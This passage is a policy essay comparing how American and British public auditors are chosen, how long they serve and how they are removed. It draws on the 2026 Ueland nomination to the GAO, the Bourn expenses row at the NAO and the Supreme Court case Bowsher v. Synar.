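| 1936 | Nearly three years | No commission existed | Fred Brown, a former Democratic senator |
| 1981 | Under a year | One list of eight names | Charles Bowsher, from the list |
| 1996 | More than two years | Interviews, then a list from each party | David Walker, on both parties' lists |
| March 2008 | About two years and nine months | Interviews, then a list from each party | Gene Dodaro, the acting head |
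| December 2025 | More than 11 months by December 2026 | Reportedly no meetings or interviews | Eric Ueland nominated |

Walker told Marketplace, in *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office* (2026), that the Senate had confirmed him, Bowsher and Dodaro unanimously. The commission seems to have been useful even when it couldn't agree on a list, because members of both parties had looked at the same candidates, and that made it easier for a president to find one neither side would oppose.

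The drawback was a long wait. Presidents and senators had little reason to hurry, since the GAO kept working under an acting head. A search that requires cross-party agreement will probably take a year or two, so it should start before the incumbent leaves. Section 703 doesn't allow for that, because the commission comes into existence only when a vacancy occurs. Unlike most vacancies, the end of a 15-year term is predictable, so this looks easy to fix.

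### The succession of 2025-26

Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025, and Brown, a longtime GAO employee, became acting head the next day. Congress appeared ready to follow the usual procedure. Ten named legislators were due to recommend candidates (Morley, 2025, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*). Six were Republicans because the party controlled both houses. One of the six was Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, who said it would be a mistake to choose somebody "real active in political processes".

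The commission then seems to have done nothing for more than ten months. Its four Democrats said that Republican leaders had never convened it and that it had not interviewed any candidates, despite requests going back two years, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally*. Democrats had an obvious interest in this account, but Republican Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also told the New York Times that the commission had never met, as The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury* reports.

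In the November 2026 elections, Republicans lost their Senate majority with effect from January. The nomination then moved very quickly:

- On 11 November, Republican staff on Paul's committee asked some Democratic offices for recommendations by 8 a.m. the next day.
- On 12 November, Paul announced a hearing for 19 November on more than a dozen nominees. The notice named all of them except the candidate for Comptroller General.
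- On 16 November, President Trump nominated Ueland.
- On 19 November, Ueland appeared before Paul's committee. Only three Republicans on the committee questioned him.
- On 1 December, the committee voted 8 to 7 to advance the nomination, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against.

The White House had probably settled on Ueland before anyone asked the Democrats for names. Press reports had mentioned him as a possible choice in October. A source told Krawzak that the White House had sent Ueland's ethics paperwork to the GAO by 13 November, before the nomination.

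It isn't clear whether the president received a list. RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), which strongly favours the nomination, cites Roll Call as reporting that the commission's six Republicans sent the White House three names. They were Ueland, Brian DeBusk, who runs a medical equipment company, and Roland Foster, a longtime congressional aide. But FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee* found no sign of a list from Congress. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, said the White House had chosen Ueland without consulting Congress.

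Both accounts could be partly true. Six members might have sent names without the commission ever acting as a body, and Peters might not count that as consultation. This matters legally because section 703 sets a minimum of three names from the commission, and names sent by only some of its members might not count.

### The case for Ueland

Ueland was chief of staff to two Republican Senate leaders, Don Nickles and Bill Frist, and then Republican staff director of the Senate Budget Committee for four years, as Krawzak (2026) recounts in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*. He later ran the White House's dealings with Congress in Trump's first term. A Comptroller General spends much of his time on requests from committees, and few candidates could know better what committees want.

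Ueland also argues that his time at the budget office would help him. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* reports that he called it a "value add" at the hearing and gave the GAO a "medium" grade, pointing to the 30 items still open on its list of high-risk government programmes. Someone who has worked on financial controls inside the executive may know where they tend to fail. A partisan past hasn't always kept people out of the post, since Fred Brown had been a Democratic senator before he held it.

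His supporters argue that nobody broke the law. RedState points out that section 703 doesn't require the commission's members to agree unanimously or across party lines. Paul noted that Democrats and Republicans had sent separate lists under Obama, and told the Democrats to stop complaining and submit theirs. James Lankford, a Republican on the committee, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law, though he wasn't sure about "the entire spirit" of it.

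Paul is right about the separate lists, and two of Ueland's most prominent critics are wrong about them. Dodaro and Walker wrote in Fortune, with the columnist Steve Hanke, that the commission must jointly develop a list and had done so since 1980. Section 703 doesn't contain the word "jointly", and in both of the last two searches the parties gave up on a joint list. But Paul's comparison leaves out the applications, interviews and months of argument that came before those lists. In 2026, an overnight deadline replaced all of that. Even if the six Republicans did send three names, the process barely complied with the law.

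### The case against Ueland

The main objection to Ueland is that he would be auditing his own recent work. A Marketplace interviewer said in a conversation with Walker that Ueland oversaw the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, which the GAO is investigating. The Daily Beast cited a New York Times count of about two dozen open GAO investigations into the Trump administration's spending. Ueland promised to resist interference and to consult the GAO's lawyers about recusing himself from particular cases. But the budget office deals with every department, so a Comptroller General who recused himself from everything it handled under him would be unable to do a large part of the job.

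His answers on impoundment did little to settle the matter. He had deliberately not read the GAO's reports on the budget office's violations, to avoid prejudging them, and he later wrote to senators that he was "not conversant" with the legal questions, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). Fear of prejudging is a strange reason for a senior official to avoid finished reports about the office where he works, especially when he is applying to run the body that wrote them. It would make more sense from a judge refusing to comment on a pending case.

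Ueland told senators that he wasn't "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". He disagreed with Vought, his boss, who had said that the GAO shouldn't exist. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked what the two men had discussed, Ueland replied that he had told Vought he wanted the job and that the conversation went no further. None of this proves that he would favour the administration, but senators had no way to test his promises before giving him a post he could hold until 2041, unless a later Congress managed to remove him.

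Even if Ueland turns out to be scrupulous, people who see him as partisan may distrust the office's findings. In an open letter reported by FedScoop, 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party regards the office's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". More than 20 former inspectors general also opposed him, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. A report criticising the administration might be more convincing coming from Ueland, because nobody could blame it on hostility to Trump, but one clearing the administration would persuade few people who already doubted it.

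Walker criticized the process, not Ueland personally. He called it "illegal, irresponsible" and bad for everyone involved, including the nominee. Murkowski likewise said she had no problem with Ueland as an individual, but objected that Congress had chosen to ignore its own law.

On the evidence so far, the objections look stronger than the defence. Ueland does have Senate experience, but a proper search could have compared it with other candidates' experience, and the Republican leaders had ten months to hold one.

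### Will the Senate confirm him?

The full Senate had not voted on Ueland by the beginning of December 2026. Republicans have been confirming nominees in large groups, with a single vote and a short debate. On 2 December they were preparing a package of 103 (Neenan, 2026, *Thuman Excluded from Senate Republicans’ Package of Trump Nominees*). But *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, has barred them from putting Ueland in a group. Ueland's nomination therefore needs separate floor time, which the leadership would rather use for other things.

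The votes are uncertain too. Tillis told Krawzak that he was "not a fan" of Ueland but did not promise to oppose him. Susan Collins of Maine called Ueland's connection with Vought "troubling", because only the GAO can sue when the executive violates the impoundment law. John Curtis of Utah had called Ueland "really qualified" but worried that he was a partisan pick. He has since been persuaded, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026).

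Republicans will also lose a vote in mid-December, when Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who won the election to finish an unexpired Senate term in Ohio, takes his seat (Talking Points Memo, *GAOing Very Strongly*, 2026). If the Senate hasn't confirmed Ueland when this Congress ends, the nomination lapses. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has said that his party will then use the traditional selection process.

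It's hard to see who besides the Senate would enforce the commission's role. Max Stier, who runs the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that campaigns for better government, called the process "an extraordinary short-circuiting" but said his side was not at the point of a lawsuit and wanted the Senate to say no. A safeguard that depends on the Senate being willing to reject a nominee is weakest when the president's party controls the Senate, which is also when the president has the best chance of installing an ally.

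### Would it help to let Congress make the appointment?

In July 1998, when Bowsher's post had been empty for nearly two years, Dan Burton of Indiana and two other members introduced a bill to take the choice of Comptroller General away from the president, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 4296* (1998). The commission would have appointed the Comptroller General by majority vote, without a presidential nomination or a Senate vote, and would no longer have had to recommend three people for the post. The bill went to a House committee and never became law. The Contrarian made a similar proposal in 2026, urging Congress to take full control of the appointment.

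The bill would have removed the president's influence but not one party's control of the commission. Under it, the six Republican members could have appointed Ueland in 2026 by themselves, without a hearing, and the doubts of Tillis, Murkowski and Collins wouldn't have mattered. To stop one party from choosing the auditor alone, the voting rule matters more than who makes the appointment. If seven of the ten members had to agree, a party with six seats would need at least one vote from the other side, which is close to the British veto.

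The proposal also has a constitutional problem. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people appointed by Congress can gather information for it but can't enforce the law, for example by bringing civil suits. A Comptroller General appointed under Burton's bill could presumably have kept auditing and reporting, but might have lost the power to sue over impounded money. Congress could avoid this by leaving the nomination with the president and having the Senate consider only nominees recommended by seven members of the commission. But a determined majority could set that rule aside because it would be part of the Senate's own procedure.

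A veto for the minority makes deadlock more likely. Deadlock may be tolerable at the GAO, because the rule on acting heads leaves the office with a caretaker whom the president didn't choose. A designer who copied the British veto without a similar rule would give the executive a reason to cause a deadlock, particularly if the executive could then fill the vacancy itself. Barring acting heads from the permanent post would also help, because they wouldn't spend the vacancy auditing people who might promote them, but it would have excluded Dodaro, whom both parties came to admire.

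Neither section 703 nor section 11 sets qualifications for the auditor. This is odd in the American case, because Title 31 sets them for the GAO's own inspector general, whom the Comptroller General must choose without regard to political affiliation, on the basis of integrity and proven ability in fields such as accounting, auditing or law. Applying the same standard to the Comptroller General wouldn't keep out many determined partisans, since most could find a field in which they qualify. A ban on anyone who had worked for the auditee in the previous few years would be much harder to get around, and it would have ruled out Ueland in November 2026 whatever the commission did. It would also exclude honest officials who know the auditee best, so it should probably last a few years and not a lifetime.

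## Setting the length of the term

Even a careful search sometimes picks the wrong person, and a longer term keeps that person in office longer. But with a short term, the executive would help choose a new auditor every few years. The US chose a term of 15 years and the UK chose ten, and neither country allows a second term.

### Why long, and why only once

An auditor on a long term will usually outlast the people she audits. A budget director who quarrels with a Comptroller General in the third year of her term is unlikely to still be in office when she is replaced.

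A long term also gives the auditor time to learn the job. Mark Schelker's *Auditors and Corporate Governance* (2008) summarises the same argument about company auditors. Opponents of compulsory rotation say that new auditors don't know the business yet, and that audits fail most often in the first few years. Several studies have linked longer-serving auditors with better accounts. But companies choose when to change auditors, and troubled ones do it more often, so those studies can't show that the change itself made the accounts worse. The argument is also weaker for a public audit office, where only the head leaves and the staff who know the departments stay.

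The ban on reappointment has a separate purpose. An auditor who hoped for a second term might become cautious towards the end of the first. A review that the Public Accounts Commission published in February 2008 ruled out renewal for the C&AG because the prospect of a second term might compromise his judgement as the renewal date approached, or make people think it had.

A single term doesn't remove every reason for leniency. Schelker describes an experiment by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, in which professional auditors judged the accounting in five reports. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half imagined working for a different company that did business with it. The first group were about 30 percent more likely to find that the accounts fully complied with the rules. If merely imagining a client can affect auditors' judgement, an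 auditor may well favour the politicians who chose her even when they can do nothing more for her.

A single term also gives the auditor no reward for doing the job well. Schelker would let a company's auditor serve a second term if the shareholders or an independent board approved it. That could work where the auditee has no say in the renewal. But the executive helps choose both the Comptroller General and the C&AG, so the ban on reappointment seems right for the GAO and the NAO.

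### How often a government gets to choose

If every auditor serves a full term and a successor takes over at once, the chance that a government faces a scheduled vacancy is its time in office divided by the length of the auditor's term. For a four-year presidency and a 15-year term, that is 4/15, or about 27 percent.

| Auditor's term | Four-year presidency | Five-year parliament | Eight-year presidency |
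|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 years | 50% | 63% | 100% |
| 10 years | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| 15 years | 27% | 33% | 53% |

With a 15-year term, nearly three-quarters of one-term presidents and almost half of two-term presidents would never have a scheduled chance to nominate a Comptroller General.

Vacancies have come a little more often than every 15 years, because some Comptrollers General leave early. Of the seven up to 2009, only three served the full term, according to the National Academy of Public Administration. Gene Dodaro has since become the fourth. There were eight departures between 1921 and 2025, or about one every 13 years, which raises the chance of a vacancy during a four-year presidency to roughly 31 percent. Another drawback of early departures is that an auditor can time her resignation to choose which president nominates her successor.

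British parties often win several elections in a row, so the figure for a single parliament understates a government's chances of reaching a scheduled vacancy. Any party that governs for ten years will reach one. The Conservatives governed for 18 years up to 1997, and Labour for the next 13. The veto held by the chair of the Public Accounts Committee therefore matters more than it would with a 15-year term.

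Long terms make vacancies rare, so each one matters more. If the Senate confirmed Eric Ueland in December 2026, he could stay for nearly 13 years after President Trump's term ends. A president therefore has more to gain from installing an ally, and the other party has more reason to fight the nomination. Long terms also make it much more likely that one party will get all or most of the appointments by luck, because 15-year terms produce only four appointments over 60 years, while five-year terms produce 12.

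### Fifteen years in 1921

Congress took federal judges as its model when it created the post of Comptroller General in 1921, according to the National Academy of Public Administration. It thought the Comptroller General needed similar independence, length of tenure and protection from removal. Judges serve for life, though, so the comparison explains why the term is long but not why it is 15 years.

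In 1953 Congress concluded that a 15-year term was too short to earn a decent pension under the ordinary federal scheme, but too long to return to a professional career afterwards. Until 1988 the law required a Comptroller General to retire at 70, according to the notes that govinfo publishes with section 703, so nobody appointed after the age of 55 could finish the term. Since then, retirement at 70 has been optional and available only after ten years in the post.

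In 2009 the National Academy's panel concluded that a fixed term was necessary for independence but that 15 years "may be unrealistically long". The panel also worried about finding candidates. Comptrollers General had been 51 on average when they took the job, so a typical appointee was committing to serve until age 66.

### Sir John Bourn's two decades

Sir John Bourn, who had no fixed term, served as C&AG for 20 years under four prime ministers, until the row over his expenses.

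Freedom of Information requests showed that Bourn had made 43 overseas visits in the three years to March 2007, taking his wife on 22 of them, and had claimed £336,000 in travel expenses. Nobody could work out the cost of his chauffeur-driven car from the NAO's accounts, because the Consolidated Fund had paid for it directly, under the same arrangement that kept MPs from cutting his salary. He announced his retirement in October 2007. The revelations had badly damaged the NAO's reputation, according to Accountancy Age's *Bourn fallout sparks NAO merger call*. Such damage is especially serious for an office that criticises other people's waste.

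Long tenure can also prolong an apparent conflict of interest, as an older case shows. Before he became C&AG, Bourn was the senior civil servant in charge of defence procurement while Britain was negotiating the first al-Yamamah arms deal with Saudi Arabia. In 1989 he announced an NAO inquiry into the deal. The report went to the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, but neither the committee nor the NAO ever published it. When police and the Serious Fraud Office asked for a copy in 2006, Bourn was still C&AG and withheld it. A successor might also have refused, but one who had not worked at the ministry would have been much harder to accuse of a conflict of interest.

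The Public Accounts Commission dealt with the expenses first, requiring the C&AG to follow the same rules as permanent secretaries, the top civil servants in each department. The chair of the NAO's audit committee would review his planned expenses and could take any concerns to the Commission, which would also receive a report on his actual spending every six months.

The Commission then hired John Tiner, a former head of the Financial Services Authority, to review how the NAO was run. In *Review of the National Audit Office's Corporate Governance* (2008), Tiner accepted that the C&AG was completely independent of the government, but found that the checks on him fell short of best practice. The Public Accounts Commission agreed, writing in its *Select Committee on Public Accounts Fifteenth Report* (2008) that the NAO's rules had given "absolute priority" to independence at the expense of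 good management.

Tiner proposed a single term of eight years. He thought a C&AG needed time to settle in and become an effective leader, but that if he stayed too long, people would identify the whole office with his personality. He also thought an occasional change of leader helps an organisation improve. He noted that auditors' fixed terms in other countries ran from five years in Norway to 15 in the US, and considered five too short for such a complex job. The Public Accounts Commission preferred ten years, saying only that the C&AG must have long enough to establish himself and gain experience.

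Neither of them worked out how often a government would get to choose the auditor. With an eight-year term, a scheduled vacancy would fall in 63 percent of five-year parliaments, compared with half for a ten-year term. On that ground, the Commission's figure of ten years seems better.

A ten-year limit would have ended Bourn's time in office at the start of 1998, long before the trips that caused the row. But a C&AG could also overspend on travel early in a term, so the new expenses rules were the more direct remedy. The accounting scholar David Heald argued in *A reform too far* that none of the reform would have happened without the press criticism of Bourn's expenses. If so, the expenses scandal prompted Parliament to limit a term that was too long for other reasons.

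### A board that can argue but not decide

Parliament also needed someone to supervise the C&AG's management of the office without influencing his audits. Tiner considered keeping the law as it was and having the Commission tell each new C&AG what standards it expected, but this would have relied on every C&AG's goodwill. He also considered giving the C&AG's powers to a board, but thought this would be a fatal mistake because it would make the board responsible for the audit opinions. In his view, a single person should form an opinion and answer for it. He recommended leaving audit judgements to the C&AG and having a board oversee the rest.

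The C&AG's board would still have decided how much of the budget went to each general area of work. The Public Accounts Commission thought this gave the board too much control, because it didn't want the board to be able to stop an audit the C&AG considered necessary or make him carry out one he didn't. It therefore left him in control of the money for audits under his statutory powers.

In July 2008 the Public Accounts Commission published a memorandum in which the NAO explained how this would work:

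- Each year the C&AG and the board agree a plan for the office's total resources, and the Commission approves it. The C&AG then takes what he needs for statutory work, which includes the accounts he must audit and the value-for-money examinations he chooses to make.
- The board can question his choice of examinations but can't add or remove any.
- The board controls what remains, which pays for things like overseas projects and audits by agreement. It can change or reject these projects, but once it has approved one, the C&AG alone decides what the audit concludes.
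- The chair and the other non-executives may not comment in public on audit judgements.

Control of the audit's funding matters because a board that could understaff the audit could influence its findings without editing the report.

The National Audit Office's board has nine members, and five are non-executives, including the chair. The Commission appoints the other four non-executives for three years, renewable once. In December 2020 it appointed two new members and gave Dame Clare Tickell a final three years, according to *Appointment of non-executive members to the NAO Board* (2020). A renewable term would be dangerous for the C&AG, but it does less harm here because board members can't soften an audit to please someone.

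Tiner's case for personal judgement was weaker in practice than in theory, because the C&AG can't have thought hard about many of the accounts he signed. In 2006-07 the NAO delivered 346 opinions on accounts before Parliament's summer recess, and he had to sign most of the accounts within a few weeks in June and July. The memorandum proposed letting senior staff sign some accounts for him, while he kept the main departmental accounts and all value-for-money reports. That would give him more time for the judgements most likely to cause a dispute with ministers.

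The NAO began to adopt the new arrangements before Parliament passed the law in March 2011. By October 2008 it had advertised for a new C&AG on a fixed ten-year term and for a chair who would act as a "critical friend" to the C&AG (Public Finance, *NAO shake-up begins with adverts for two top posts*). Andrew Likierman, a professor at London Business School, became the first chair. The job took one day a week, and his first task was to oversee the search for the new C&AG (Accountancy Age, *Likierman to chair National Audit Office*).

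### Who audits the Comptroller General?

The GAO has no governing board like the NAO's. It has an inspector general, who audits and investigates the GAO and must keep the Comptroller General and Congress informed of fraud and other serious problems. But the Comptroller General appoints and supervises the inspector general, and can remove her, under section 705 of Title 31 (govinfo).

The only real restriction on removal is that the Comptroller General must send both houses of Congress detailed written reasons at least 30 days beforehand. Congress can complain or hold a hearing in that time, but section 705 gives it no power to block the removal.

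A GAO inspector general who looked into the Comptroller General's travel bills would be investigating her own boss, who might have a decade left in office. Congress created the GAO to avoid such conflicts in the rest of the government. The British arrangement is better, because the Commission chooses most of the people who watch over the C&AG, and he can't dismiss them. Congress could get much the same protection by having its own leaders choose the GAO's inspector general, without changing how the GAO audits the executive.

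### Pensions and later jobs

An auditor limited to one term may need another job afterwards, a problem the NAO's memorandum pointed out in 2008. A C&AG with unlimited tenure could stay until he retired, but one who starts a ten-year term at 50 will leave at 60 and may spend the last years of the term thinking about his next job.

The United States gives the Comptroller General a pension large enough that she doesn't need to work again. Those who complete the term receive their full salary for life from the age of 65. Someone who has served ten years also qualifies on reaching 70 or becoming permanently disabled. This is cheap because so few people qualify. In 2009, pensions for two former Comptrollers General together cost just over $300,000 a year, according to the National Academy of Public Administration. A third, David Walker, did not qualify because he had resigned after less than ten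 years.

These conditions give a Comptroller General a strong reason to stay, but they also make it expensive to resign on principle. A 60-year-old in good health who left in protest in her fourteenth year wouldn't meet any of them. To soften this, the panel suggested letting the pension build up in thirds after five, ten and 15 years. It noted that more people might then apply for the job, but fewer might finish the term.

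Britain instead restricts the jobs a C&AG can take after leaving office. The Public Accounts Commission wanted to ban former C&AGs for life from any post filled by the government and from any body that the NAO had audited, so that no job could look like a reward. Parliament limited the ban to two years. During that time, section 15 of HM Treasury's 2011 Act also stops a former C&AG from selling services to the Crown or to those bodies, so he can't avoid the ban by working as a consultant.

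The Commission was also worried about private employers, especially defence contractors and other suppliers to the government. It wanted former C&AGs to consult an outside committee before taking any job and to obey the committee's decision. The Act only requires them to consult someone, and only about the kinds of job that the Commission specifies.

A two-year ban is short compared with a ten-year term. A minister could still hint at a good post afterwards, though a C&AG would be unwise to rely on it, since the minister might be out of office by then. A lifetime ban would remove the temptation but would put off good candidates in their forties and fifties, who would have to give up most of the public sector for good. Britain could instead lengthen the ban and pay a full pension while it lasts, which would cost very little because only one person holds the job at a time.

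### Term lengths and term limits in American states

The best available test of these ideas comes from the American states, whose auditors serve terms of different lengths. Schelker compared the states using Moody's ratings of their long-term bonds from 1990 to 1999. Moody's gives better ratings to states it thinks are more likely to repay their debts, and he took better ratings as a sign of well-run finances under effective scrutiny. He excluded states whose auditor the executive had appointed, which left 283 observations, each covering one state in one year. He also adjusted for differences in debt, income, population, unemployment and other factors.

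States that limited the auditor's time in office, typically to two four-year terms, had credit ratings about three-quarters of a category higher than otherwise similar states. One category is the gap between Aa1 and Aa2. A fixed term alone made no reliable difference compared with letting the legislature dismiss the auditor at any time.

The results for the length of the term were much less clear. Some of Schelker's models suggested that ratings were worse with both very short and very long terms, and the estimates from his fullest models imply that the best length is around four years. He was right not to calculate an optimum, because he had recorded auditors with no fixed term as having a term of zero years, and they made up about a third of the sample. The apparent weakness of short terms may therefore reflect auditors who could lose their jobs at any moment, which is a separate problem.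 The pattern also didn't hold up in later versions of the study. In *Auditor Terms and Term Limits in the Public Sector*, Schelker (2009) called the results on term length ambiguous, and Schelker (2012) found no clear evidence of an effect. The result for term limits held up in both versions.

Even the result for term limits should be treated with caution. Only about 9 percent of the observations in the 2008 paper, or roughly 25, involved a limit, and they may come from only a few states. State laws on auditors rarely change, so Schelker couldn't compare the same state before and after it adopted a limit. States that limit their auditors' terms may simply be better run in ways his adjustments missed. A credit rating is also a very indirect measure of an auditor's work.

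In several of Schelker's models, states where the auditor was easier to remove also had better ratings. He suggests that the risk of dismissal may make auditors work harder when the executive doesn't control dismissal. He had too few cases to test what happens when the executive does control it.

These studies give some support for limiting an auditor's total time in office, and so for ending open-ended tenure like Bourn's. They provide less evidence about a single term, because an auditor limited to two four-year terms still has to seek the second. Since no state in the 2008 data had a term longer than ten years, the studies can't show whether the GAO's 15-year term is too long.

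## Limiting removal

A 15-year term protects an auditor only if it is hard to end early. In both countries the executive can dismiss the auditor if enough legislators help. How much help it needs depends on the voting rules and on whether anyone checks the reasons for dismissal.

### The American and British rules

Congress can remove a Comptroller General in two ways. It can impeach him, which takes a majority of the House to charge him and two-thirds of the Senate to convict him. Or it can pass a joint resolution, after giving him notice and the chance of a hearing. Section 703 of Title 31, as published by govinfo, allows a joint resolution only for one of five causes:

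- permanent disability
- inefficiency
- neglect of duty
- malfeasance, which means wrongdoing in office
- a felony, or conduct involving moral turpitude (seriously immoral behaviour, such as fraud)

These rules also cover the Deputy Comptroller General. They don't mention an acting head, so the person running the GAO during a vacancy may not have this protection.

Under the British 2011 Act, the monarch may remove the C&AG on an address of both Houses of Parliament. The Act lists no causes and doesn't require notice or a hearing, so MPs and peers could vote out a C&AG because they disliked one of his reports without breaking the Act.

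### Counting the votes

A joint resolution goes through the same steps as a bill, so the number of votes it needs depends on whether the president vetoes it. The American figures below assume that every seat is filled and every member votes.

| | The executive wants the auditor out | The executive wants the auditor to stay |
|---|---|---|
| US, joint resolution | 218 of 435 in the House and 51 of 100 in the Senate | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, to override a veto |
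| US, impeachment | 218 in the House and 67 in the Senate | The same |
| UK, address of both Houses | A simple majority in the Commons and in the Lords | The same, but some of the government's own MPs would usually have to rebel |

In practice, 51 senators probably wouldn't be enough. Opponents can block a vote on most measures until 60 senators agree to end debate, and section 703 makes no exception for removing a Comptroller General. But a majority of senators could change that practice if they cared enough about the result.

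In Britain the House of Lords is the main obstacle to a government that wants to remove the C&AG, because the government usually controls the Commons. No party has a majority in the Lords, and its members never face an election. The Commons can eventually pass most bills over the Lords' objections, but it can't override them on an address. The government could still use a bill to change the 2011 Act, though the Lords could delay that bill for about a year.

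In the United States, a Comptroller General who has been captured by the president is harder to remove than one who keeps finding him at fault. When the president wants a Comptroller General gone, the removal resolution needs only ordinary majorities in Congress, which his party may already have. But he can veto a resolution to remove one who goes easy on him, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Impeachment avoids the veto, but the Constitution reserves it for treason, bribery and "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors", which don't obviously include writing lenient reports.

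Congress has never removed a Comptroller General. Justice Byron White wrote in his 1986 dissent in the Supreme Court case *Bowsher v. Synar* that nobody had even threatened to remove any of the six who had served by then. Of the three who have left since, two finished their terms and one resigned.

Parliament also seems never to have removed a C&AG. Sir John Bourn announced his retirement during the row over his expenses, so nobody had to propose an address for his removal. Most auditors in serious trouble would probably leave the same way, and a removal rule does not protect them from pressure to do so. Whether they should be protected depends on who is applying the pressure and why.

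### Woodrow Wilson's veto

Congress originally wanted the power to remove the Comptroller General without the president's involvement. In 1920 it passed a bill that would have let the two houses do so by concurrent resolution. President Wilson vetoed it because he believed the Constitution didn't allow Congress either to limit the president's power to remove officials or to exercise that power itself.

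Some members tried to override the veto and failed. During that debate, one asked whether the rest of the bill would survive if the Supreme Court later agreed with Wilson about removal. Another replied, "Certainly," so they evidently cared more about having an auditor than about being able to fire him.

Congress took up the bill again in 1921, at first with the same removal clause. Representative Sisson, a supporter, said in May that the clause would give Congress "absolute control of the man's destiny in office". But before the bill became law in June, Congress replaced the concurrent resolution in the clause with a joint resolution.

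This met only part of Wilson's objection, because the president still couldn't fire the auditor himself. But it gave the president a say in whether the executive branch's auditor kept his job. Under the 1920 bill, ordinary majorities in both houses could have removed a Comptroller General who was shielding the president, but since 1921 such majorities have also needed the president's agreement.

### The deficit law in *Bowsher v. Synar*

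The Supreme Court examined the removal rule 65 years later, in a case where nobody was trying to remove anyone. The dispute was about the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its sponsors. It set a maximum federal deficit for each year from 1986 to 1991, when the limit would reach zero. If the deficit went too far over the limit, automatic spending cuts would follow, half from defence and half from everything else that the Act didn't exempt. The procedure had four steps:

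1. The White House budget office and the Congressional Budget Office each estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts to every programme. They then sent the Comptroller General a joint report.
2. The Comptroller General reviewed their figures, used his own judgement where he disagreed, and reported the final cuts to the president.
3. The president had to order exactly those cuts.
4. The cuts took effect unless Congress passed other savings in time.

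Congress chose the Comptroller General for this job because he seemed independent of both sides. Representative Richard Gephardt described the arrangement as a wall that kept the decisions away from both the president and Congress.

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of the president signing it. In July 1986 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the Comptroller General could not do the job the Act had given him.

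Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote the main opinion, which four other justices joined. His argument went like this:

- The Comptroller General was executing the law. He had to interpret the Act, make judgements about the facts and then tell the president what to cut.
- Congress makes laws but may not execute them. Once it has passed a law, it can control how officials carry it out only by passing another one.
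- Officials obey whoever can fire them. The person who appointed an official no longer has any hold over him, but the person who can remove him does.
- Congress could remove the Comptroller General, so it controlled him. Through him, it would be executing the law.

Burger thought the Comptroller General would want to please Congress to avoid giving it a reason to remove him, even though Congress had never used its removal power. The lower court had called this "here-and-now subservience". Burger noted that Congress could override a presidential veto of a removal. He also thought the listed causes for removal, such as "inefficiency", were vague enough to cover almost anything Congress might hold against a Comptroller General.

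Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. He thought courts should assume that Congress would obey its own law and remove a Comptroller General only for a listed cause. He also saw no evidence that Congress had ever threatened one over policy. Stevens relied instead on the Comptroller General's ordinary work. Four of the office's five main duties in investigating public money were explicitly for Congress, which made the Comptroller General its agent. The 1985 Act let this agent set policy for the whole country, which Congress can do only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president.

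White thought the fear of subservience was far-fetched. To remove a Comptroller General against the president's wishes, Congress would have to hold a hearing, find a listed cause and win two-thirds of both houses, which is more than impeachment requires. White quoted a 1939 study of the office by Harvey Mansfield, who thought a Comptroller General was safe unless he was publicly immoral, dishonest or losing his mind. Mansfield wanted the president to control many of the Comptroller General's functions, so he had no motive to exaggerate the office's independence.

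White added that Congress had much better ways to put pressure on a Comptroller General, such as cutting his pay, budget or staff, taking away some of his duties, or abolishing the post. He also pointed out that Burger was wrong to quote Sisson's remark about "absolute control" as evidence of the removal clause's purpose, because Sisson was talking about the version that left the president out.

### Does an unused power to dismiss make an auditor obedient?

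White's account of the incentives seems better than Burger's. A threat of dismissal works only if the auditor thinks someone might carry it out, and the history gives him little reason to think so. Conditions were probably most hostile in the 1930s, when President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to break up the office. From 1935 his party held more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, but Congress still let the first Comptroller General finish his term in 1936.

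Events since 2025 also fit White's view. Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses while the GAO repeatedly ruled that the administration had broken the impoundment law. The GAO's opponents in the House tried to cut its budget and restrict its lawsuits, two of the methods White had in mind. If fear of removal made a Comptroller General subservient, it should have discouraged the impoundment rulings in Dodaro's last year, since those were the decisions most likely to get him fired. It could still have affected less prominent reports without anyone outside noticing.

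A weakness in White's argument is that he treated the president's part in removal as a protection. This made sense in *Bowsher*, where the worry was that Congress would dominate the Comptroller General. But the GAO mainly audits the executive branch, so the president is often the person most likely to want a Comptroller General gone. His signature is then easy to get, and the auditor has to rely on the 60-vote practice in the Senate, the hearing and the need to name a cause. These are real obstacles, but they fall well short of making removal "practically impossible", as White described it.

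Burger's general point that officials fear whoever can fire them is sensible, but it applies much more strongly to someone whose boss can dismiss him at any time without giving a reason.

Stevens probably had the best explanation of why the GAO depends on Congress. Congress commissions nearly all of the GAO's work and votes its budget every year, which would make a Comptroller General attentive to Congress even if nobody could remove him.

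### An auditor who can report but not enforce

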